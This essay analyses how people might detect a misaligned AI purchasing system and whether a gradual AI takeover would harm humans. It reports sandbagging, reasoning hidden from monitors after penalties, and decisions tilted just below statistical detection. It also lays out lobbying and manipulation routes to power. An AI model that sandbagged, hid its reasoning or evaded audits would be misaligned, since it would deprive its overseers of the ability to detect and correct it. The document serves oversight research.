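The most direct way to detect misalignment would be to examine the model itself. Researchers in *interpretability* study the numbers and signals inside a model to work out what it represents and how it reaches its answers. If the purchasing system keeps track of how many data centres each order will lead to, researchers might find some sign of this inside it even when its behaviour looks perfect. In principle, this method could expose all three types of misaligned system.

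Suppose, generously, that researchers had a tool that flagged 90% of misaligned systems and only 5% of aligned ones. In the worked example, the purchasing system had a 7.6% chance of being misaligned after its clean record and its refusal to strike. That chance would fall to about 0.9% if the tool didn't flag the system and rise to 60% if it did. We would learn more from one test with this tool than from any number of further clean years, because an accumulating system would be much less likely to pass the test than an aligned one.

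Nobody can currently vouch for error rates like these. To measure them, researchers would need many systems whose hidden aims they already knew. They can train such systems deliberately, and Carlsmith describes a contest in which one team gives a model a hidden pattern of behaviour and another tries to remove it, perhaps without being able to train on the inputs that trigger it. He also suggests using AIs as lie detectors. One model would lie, and another, perhaps with access to the first model's internals, would have to detect the lies and explain how it did so. A tool that worked on these artificial cases might still miss an aim that had arisen by accident.

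Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced AI might adapt to this kind of examination as well, though they think this would probably be harder for it than passing an ordinary test. Developers could cause the problem themselves if they retrain a model every time the tool raises an alarm, because the retrained model may have the same aim but no longer set off the alarm. It would be safer to keep at least one tool out of training and use it only for checking.

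Sometimes there would be no harmful plan to find, as with Bostrom's AI that wanted to please its sponsor. An examiner might have noticed that its goal was slightly wrong, but would also have had to foresee where the mistake would lead.

### Does its written reasoning give it away?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it without knowing how the model works inside. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. In its reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers deliberately, but then guessed that this was really a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Someone who saw only the answers would have recorded honest behaviour, without learning from the reasoning that the model was honest at least partly because it suspected a test.

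Written reasoning is most useful against an impulsive system, which may state its motives, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. It could also expose a waiting system that had to think through its plan in writing. It might even expose the purchasing system, if a reviewer found that the system had written the same remark beside thousands of orders, that both bids were equal and it should take the one that leads to more servers.

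But an accumulating system may not need to write that down. Choosing between two equal bids takes very little thought, and a preference might affect the choice without appearing in the explanation. The lack of a suspicious remark is therefore much weaker evidence that the system broke a tie fairly than that it isn't planning a complicated break-in, which is difficult to plan without written steps.

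Written reasoning also becomes less reliable if developers punish what they find in it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that developers penalised for deceptive reasoning. It eventually learned to hide the signs and went on misbehaving. Carlsmith suggests keeping the written reasoning away from the process that rewards the model, so that the model has less reason to make it look good. Developers would then have to read about bad intentions without immediately training the model to stop expressing them.

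### How much data would reveal tilted advice?

A client could check whether the system's decisions lean in one direction, whereas the methods so far look for a motive or a broken rule. Kovařík and colleagues include something like this bias in their model, where the AI can obey the rules, break them, or do whatever best serves its own aim without any risk of detection. The developer can't distinguish the third option from obedience, so a misaligned AI never has a reason simply to obey. The purchasing system takes this option when it settles a tie in its own favour, but whether people can detect that depends on how many ties they can examine.

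Suppose that in each tie, one bid would lead to more data centres and the other wouldn't. An unbiased buyer would choose the first about 50% of the time. To find out whether the purchasing system chooses it more often, an auditor compares its decisions with a similar number made by unbiased buyers. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

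With the 1.96, the auditor would wrongly accuse an unbiased system 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of the size the auditor is looking for.

| How often the system picks the bid it favours | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 390 |
| 55% | About 1,600 |
| 52% | About 9,800 |
| 51% | About 39,000 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it. A system that settled every tie in its own favour would stand out after a few dozen decisions, if anyone checked. Detecting a tilt from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 decisions in each group. A client that sees 400 such ties a year would need almost a century to collect that many, whereas 4,000 such clients pooling their records would have enough in about nine days. The developer probably holds all these records already, but an independent auditor might need legal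 authority to see them.

The check also limits how much a system can gain without getting caught. Suppose the purchasing system handles $5 billion of tied bids a year. Settling every tie for its favoured suppliers would send them $2.5 billion more than a coin toss would, while a tilt of one percentage point would send them only $50 million more. So even if the auditor never proves anything, an accumulating system that is trying to avoid detection has to gain much more slowly.

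Deciding which bids really were equal is harder than the arithmetic, and the purchasing system may be the only one that has studied them all. The auditor also needs unbiased decisions for comparison, but human buyers have habits of their own, and another AI from the same developer may lean the same way. He also has to guess which preference to test for. If he doesn't know that the system favours data centres, he might test a hundred possible preferences, and about five would look suspicious by chance. Keeping false alarms rare across all hundred would take about 93,000 decisions in each group instead of 39,000.

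A real tilt may still have an innocent cause. The favoured suppliers might deliver on time more often, or their brochures might have been common in the system's training data. But a client can correct a tilt without knowing its cause, for example by settling ties at random.

Statistics are much less help with rare decisions. A company that builds one factory every five years will never have enough cases to detect a small bias in an AI's advice about where to build. Pooling such decisions wouldn't help much either, because no two are alike.

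### Measures that need no motive

Because the accumulating system is so hard to expose, people could measure what they would lose if they had misjudged it. They can do this without deciding what the system wants.

The simplest measure of dependence is how long a client could keep working without the system. A client can test this by switching the system off for a weekend and having its staff or another supplier place the orders. The result would still be valid if a misaligned system behaved perfectly during the exercise while waiting to defect, because the exercise tests whether the factory keeps running without it.

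The result also shows how much dismissing the system would cost. In the earlier example, a standby supplier that could take over in two days instead of four weeks would cut that cost from $200 million to about $14 million.

A second measure is how much of the system's work anyone still checks. A client can test this by slipping a few deliberately bad recommendations in among the real ones and counting how many staff catch. The number of orders staff reject is a poor guide, since it might fall because the system has improved or because staff have stopped reading. If staff used to catch nine out of ten planted recommendations and now catch two, they have lost much of their ability to judge the system, even if its real advice is excellent.

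Clients could also record how often anyone takes a permission away. If they have raised the system's spending limit 5,000 times and lowered it twice, their right to lower it may not mean much in practice.

Concentration matters across the whole economy. Economists often measure it with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares in percentage points. If ten purchasing services each have 10% of the market, the index is 10 × 10², or 1,000, and the market looks competitive. But if six of them run on the same underlying model, the shares counted by model are one of 60% and four of 10%, and the index is 60² + 4 × 10², or 4,000. A hidden aim in that model would affect 60% of the market.

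None of these measures can show that anything is wrong. A perfectly aligned system could score just as badly, since people can depend on something that has no bad intent, as they have on electricity for a century. But people can use the measures to decide when to stop granting a system more authority. For example, a client might decide in advance not to raise the system's spending limit unless the client could manage for a month without it.

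The rule costs money, because the client has to pay for a standby supplier it may never use, while its competitors save by going without one. Individual clients also can't measure concentration, because each knows only which service it bought. To find out how much of the economy one model was running, somebody would have to collect that information from all of them, along with the name of the model behind each service.

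## Would a takeover without betrayal still be bad for people?

Suppose the purchasing system never openly defects, and after thirty years most of industry serves its aims. The people living then might be richer than anyone today but have no way to redirect industry. Whether that would be bad for them depends on what they get to keep and for how long.

### Serving people for pay

Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Barnett points out that an AI could fit this definition either because it shares the person's values or because the person pays it. The AI in his example, which sells its services to buy paperclips, is aligned only in the second sense.

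Barnett thinks much of the disagreement about how hard alignment is stems from whether people believe we need AIs to share our values or only to work for pay. Giving an AI our values may be extremely hard, because a powerful AI that pursued a slightly mistaken aim as far as it could could cause a huge loss. Getting an AI to work for pay only requires a society in which trade and contracts benefit both sides, though Barnett adds that AIs might also need to absorb some of our culture and lean towards compromise.

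Barnett compares people in the future he describes to pensioners, living on their investments and on older legal privileges such as welfare payments. The old could not defend their savings by force today, but the young don't seize them, and proposing it would be very unpopular. He expects AIs to inherit that custom along with our laws. They would also have selfish reasons to keep it. They need secure property to make long-term plans, and since each generation of AIs will become obsolete, an AI that helped to rob one obsolete group would set a precedent for robbing its own. So he thinks people could have a bright future even if beings whose preferences we don't share eventually fill the universe.

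Pensioners have protections that people under AI control might lack. They vote, they have children and grandchildren, and young people expect to grow old themselves. An AI can expect to become obsolete but not to become human, so it could support a rule that protected obsolete AIs but not people.

The purchasing system already serves its clients in Barnett's second sense, because their business helps it get data centres built. The clients would not learn how much this differs from sharing their values unless serving them stopped being useful to the system.

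### Lawful and peaceful, but not voluntary

In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a critic pointed out that Barnett had argued only against violent takeover, while Carlsmith's essay was about takeover in general. Barnett replied that most people use the term to mean violent or unlawful takeover. He conceded that his argument did not address a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand control to AIs over time.

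That concession covers the future in which the purchasing system keeps winning contracts. The critic wanted a broader concession, because a takeover can be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary. He gave two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AIs invent an ideology as contagious as communism and Christianity combined, and people worship the AIs and accept starvation so that the robot economy can grow. In the other, AIs bribe some politicians to legalise heat pollution from factories that can copy themselves. The factories spread across the ocean floor until the oceans boil, killing everyone except the people the AIs bribed and protected.

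Barnett answered that it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative futures, and that most realistic cases would be morally ambiguous. He said boiling the oceans would be violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. The critic then changed the example to use legal lobbying instead of bribes, and noted that people don't usually call coal companies violent, although their pollution melts the icecaps and causes floods.

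The pollution example shows a gap in the case for trade, because a contract needs consent only from the people who sign it. Suppose 3,000 manufacturers each save $1 million a year through the purchasing system, and the data centres it favours raise the electricity bills of 20 million households by $200 a year each. The manufacturers gain $3 billion a year, while the households lose $4 billion without having agreed to any of the contracts. A government that didn't rely on the same system for advice about electricity could tax the data centres and compensate the households.

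Barnett is right that nobody can draw a sharp line between persuasion and propaganda, but the people being influenced would have the same difficulty. If an AI gradually talked people into wanting more data centres, they would say they had chosen them.

### Getting what we can measure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes people losing control in a similarly undramatic way. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many messages and see which ones work. But I can't find out by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can achieve easily measured goals and how well we can achieve the others.

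People would use measures as stand-ins for what they cared about. This would work for a while, but he expects that the measures would eventually stop reflecting what people cared about.

| What AIs learn to increase | What people wanted | What they eventually get |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Useful goods and services | Manipulated customers, captured regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors' wealth on paper | Real influence over the world | Advisers who persuade investors that they have had an effect |
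| A reported sense of security | Less crime | Hidden failures and suppressed complaints |
| Laws that appear to help | Solutions to real problems | Convincing stories, and less ability to notice the problems |

People would notice the early failures and improve the measures. For example, if clients judged a purchasing system only by the price of parts, it might buy cheap ones that soon broke. If the clients then started counting breakages in the first year, it might buy parts that lasted thirteen months. Christiano expects that fixing the measures will become too complicated for people, who would then hand the work to AIs trained to do well on some further measure. A country that slowed down to avoid this would fall behind economically and militarily.

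He thinks there may never be a point when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would feel vaguely uneasy, but people really would be getting richer for a time, and what the AIs did would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Reasonable people could argue that the AIs' purposes were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. By the time our descendants reached other stars, today's human values would be one fairly weak influence among many.

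None of these AIs needs a secret plan, but they are still misaligned in the sense used here because they pursue a measure that people never wanted for its own sake. So a developer could remove every AI that was secretly waiting to defect and still end up in this situation.

The argument depends on AI helping much more with easily measured goals than with other goals, which might be false. An AI that can work out what will persuade Bob might also be able to explain to him what Alice's policies would do, and Bob might pay for that. But he would need to tell a good explanation from one that only satisfied him, and a company selling explanations could measure his satisfaction much more easily than the quality of the explanations.

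### What if institutions stop needing people?

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term *gradual disempowerment* for a slow loss of human influence, as opposed to a sudden loss of control. They argue that institutions have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. Once machines can fill all these roles more cheaply, an institution can keep going whether or not people are content with it.

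Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses 35% of its revenue and will probably negotiate. Years later, taxes on wages provide only 5% of its revenue, and taxes on data centres provide most of the rest. The same strike would now cost it 2.5%. People may still have the vote, but politicians would have much less to fear from ignoring an election result.

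Kulveit and colleagues argue that a takeover can happen simply because AIs keep improving and employers, governments and individuals keep choosing the better or cheaper option. No AI has to plan it, and AIs don't have to coordinate to gain power. They expect people to choose AIs over humans for almost every role in society, including work, art and companionship.

A misaligned AI would still benefit from a general strike achieving nothing, even if it had done nothing to bring that about. If the purchasing system wanted to avoid opposition to its data centres, for example, this would make it easier.

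*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a serious weakness in a scenario that might take decades. If half the workforce lost their jobs, a country might elect a government that stopped the building of data centres, or become too disorderly to build them. But voters could force a halt much more easily while the government still depended on their taxes.

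### Who gets to spend the profits?

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that gradual disempowerment would end with AIs in charge. He separates making decisions from owning the results. If a shareholder lets an AI run her company, she no longer makes the decisions but can still spend the profits. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power and will use their votes to do so. If each has an AI that reliably does what they ask, he expects some people to keep most of the power even if they never cooperate with one another.

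One of the paper's authors replied with a thought experiment about two rival teams of people and AIs. Only the more powerful team will survive the week. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's people ask for the same thing but insist on staying in charge. The author predicts that team A will survive and that its people will no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why keeping people in charge should put team B at a disadvantage. B's AI could seek power the same way as A's, and let people decide only what to do with the resources in the long run. Keeping the people alive would take a tiny fraction of those resources.

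He accepted that getting an AI to defer to people might take extra work, and estimated what that would cost in a race between two AI companies. Company B is equally likely to have any lead from three months behind to three months ahead. If it spends one month on alignment, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. If that month's work has a 50% chance of succeeding, people at B keep control in

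2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

of cases, compared with 1/2 if alignment had taken no extra time. This is a large loss, but Greenblatt describes it as a failure to align AI, made worse by a rival that didn't care about control. He doesn't consider it gradual disempowerment.

The two sides differ most over whether staying in charge would set people back once or slow their growth permanently. If it makes team B 10% smaller than team A and both then grow equally fast, B will always be 10% smaller. But if it makes B grow two percentage points a year more slowly, B will be half A's size after about 35 years and a quarter after 70.

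The author expects people to be tempted repeatedly to give up some safety. An AI that did exactly what its owner asked might offer to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. The author thinks people would say yes. Somebody who accepted ten such offers in a row would have about a 35% chance of ending up with an aligned AI.

In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors confirmed that the claim goes further still. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI to represent them, those AIs would not necessarily solve important collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each does better by leaving it to others. For example, politicians in every country might prefer to keep people in charge of the army, while each country's loyal AI advises automating it because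 a neighbour will. On the other hand, loyal AIs might be much better than people at negotiating a treaty and checking that others follow it. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, so "not necessarily" seems about right.

Another participant doubted that personal AIs would be so loyal. He imagined asking one for help. It would agree that people were losing power and needed to reform the government, but say that its overseers didn't allow it to give advice on that, and offer to talk about mental health instead.

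A critic in the comments on *Gradual disempowerment* asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AIs in power rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Christiano's story about investors might be part of an answer, since the investors own everything on paper but their advisers control what they believe about it. But that story supports Greenblatt in one respect, because advisers who deceive the people they work for are misaligned.

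His objection is therefore much stronger against the paper than against the future considered here. He assumes that AIs do what their owners ask, whereas the purchasing system is misaligned from the start. Its developer can spend the profits, but the system still influences which factories and power stations there are to buy.

Even if Greenblatt is right, most people might not be much better off. He grants that nearly everyone could lose their jobs quickly and says the typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring. Another participant worried that one to three people would end up with all the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates extreme concentration of power among people, like a catastrophe caused by misalignment, as about ten times as likely as gradual disempowerment.

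The same essay questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern much better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This argument is reasonable if people know the AI is aligned, but the purchasing system's clients can't tell whether theirs is, so they wouldn't know whether handing over control was wise.

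### The price of efficiency

Gradual disempowerment happens through choices that each look sensible. In March 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a general reason for distrusting such choices in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. By autonomy he roughly means the ability of an individual, family, community, nation or culture to survive and pursue its plans even when others act against it. He argues that people who think in economic terms tend to overlook autonomy because the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to see and count.

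A client of the purchasing system could make this mistake without getting any of its sums wrong. Suppose a standby supplier charges $5 million a year, and each year there is a one in fifty chance of a dispute that stops the system from working for that client. As in the earlier example, the interruption costs the client $200 million without the standby and about $14 million with it. The standby therefore saves the client an average of

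(200 − 14)/50 = $3.7 million

a year. That is less than its price, so the client cancels.

If thousands of clients do the same, the standby suppliers close. Finding a replacement might then take a year instead of four weeks, at $50 million a week. Each client's average loss would rise from $4 million to $52 million a year. Together, the clients would have lost the ability to withstand a dispute, even though each had followed its accountants' advice.

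Autonomy has drawbacks too, and few people would want to grow all their own food just to avoid depending on farmers. Depending on a thousand competing farms is also much safer than depending on one supplier. Ngo's definition matters most when the other party might turn hostile, so the value of staying independent of an AI depends heavily on how likely it is to be misaligned. Clients who assume the AI can't be misaligned will always decide that independence is not worth the trouble.

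### Three kinds of lost power

People could lose some kinds of power and keep others. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- *Domination* means that AIs have illegitimate power over people, such as the power to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter or form social connections.
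- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

Having power over somebody isn't always domination. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who controls the players' training with their consent and for their good. An AI that pays people to work is harder to classify. On one view, its power over them is acceptable as long as they benefit. On another, which Bales favours, the AI has to use that power for their sake. An AI that hires people only to get more data centres doesn't meet that condition.

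He also doubts that AIs would need force to get people's work or to stop people from threatening them, since trade might do both better. But peaceful trade can still give one side power over the other. He mentions critics who accuse China of gaining such power through its Belt and Road investments abroad, and others who accuse the United States of gaining it through the international lending institutions it supports.

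An AI's motive to dominate people might be temporary. A weak AI can't dominate people, and an extremely strong one may have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. An AI that became stronger than this might leave people alone, or it might take the resources they live on without dominating them.

Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs with goals that cover long periods and vast scales, and he considers the case for expecting such AIs speculative. The purchasing system in the example has such a goal by assumption. Even AIs with much narrower goals might shape civilisation by accident if there were enough of them.

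### Richer, poorer, or without a say?

Bales mostly leaves open how bad each kind of loss would be. A takeover without betrayal could turn out in at least three ways for the people living through it.

**People could prosper with less power.** This is Barnett's forecast, and growth makes it possible even if people's share of the economy becomes very small. Suppose people receive all income today and their number stays the same. Let *G* be how many times larger the economy becomes, *s* the share of income that people still receive, and *k* how many times more expensive the things they buy become relative to everything else. Their average standard of living, compared with today's, is then

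*s* × *G* / *k*

If the economy grows a hundredfold and people receive 5% of its income, they are five times as well off as today. The AIs receive nineteen times as much as all the people together, but people could have good houses, good doctors and plenty of free time.

Whether people receive that 5% depends on whether AIs or their owners respect people's property, so the arguments about pensioners, precedent and the rule of law matter most here. Greenblatt's objections support this outcome too, but only for people who own something or whose government taxes those who do. An average also doesn't show how evenly the money is distributed.

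**People could become slowly poorer.** This might happen because their share shrinks or because AIs bid up the price of land and electricity.

| People's share of an economy 100 times larger | Living standard if relative prices stay the same | Living standard if what people buy costs 10 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 5% | 5 times today's | Half of today's |
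| 1% | The same as today's | A tenth of today's |

Greenblatt points out that feeding everyone now takes only about 1% of the world's output. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would take about 0.01% at unchanged relative prices. Another participant replies that food is a very low standard, and that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output. That would still be only 1% of the larger economy.

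Widespread poverty in a very rich economy would mean that whoever controlled it was unwilling to give up even 1% of it. This is a risk if institutions no longer need people, because people with nothing to withhold can't bargain for that 1%. Thompson's patient AI would leave people enough to keep them productive, but only while it wanted what they produced. Legalised pollution could also make people poorer without reducing their incomes, by ruining things they get free, such as clean water.

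The years of transition may be the most dangerous for ordinary people. When the economy is only twice as large as today's, employers may already have replaced most workers, and maintaining today's standard of living for everyone would still take half of all output. That share would fall to 1% once the economy was a hundred times larger.

**People could lose any say over the long-run future, whether they were rich or poor.** Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People on Earth might run their own affairs and live very well, but they would still be disenfranchised, because nearly everything that happened in the galaxy would be beyond their influence.

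Christiano's argument about measures points most directly to this outcome. It doesn't require anyone to be poor, and he expects people to get richer for a while as their influence fades. Barnett hardly disputes that this could happen, but he doesn't consider it a catastrophe.

Whether such a takeover would be bad depends partly on what the AIs do with their power. Bales says it matters whether their civilisation is morally good, and whether we are morally required to put vast resources to good use or a flourishing Earth is enough. If an AI purchasing system covered the galaxy with data centres in which nobody enjoyed anything, people who cared only about their grandchildren's comfort might be content, but those who had hoped for a galaxy full of happy lives would have lost nearly everything they hoped for.

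Bales adds that the answer may change once the AIs exist. If they had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. But it wouldn't follow that people who still had a choice should create them.

Prosperity also becomes less secure when people lose their say in how the economy is run. Voters who dislike a pension cut can replace the government that made it. People who had lived comfortably on an AI-run economy for a century would have no way to prevent or reverse a cut in their payments.
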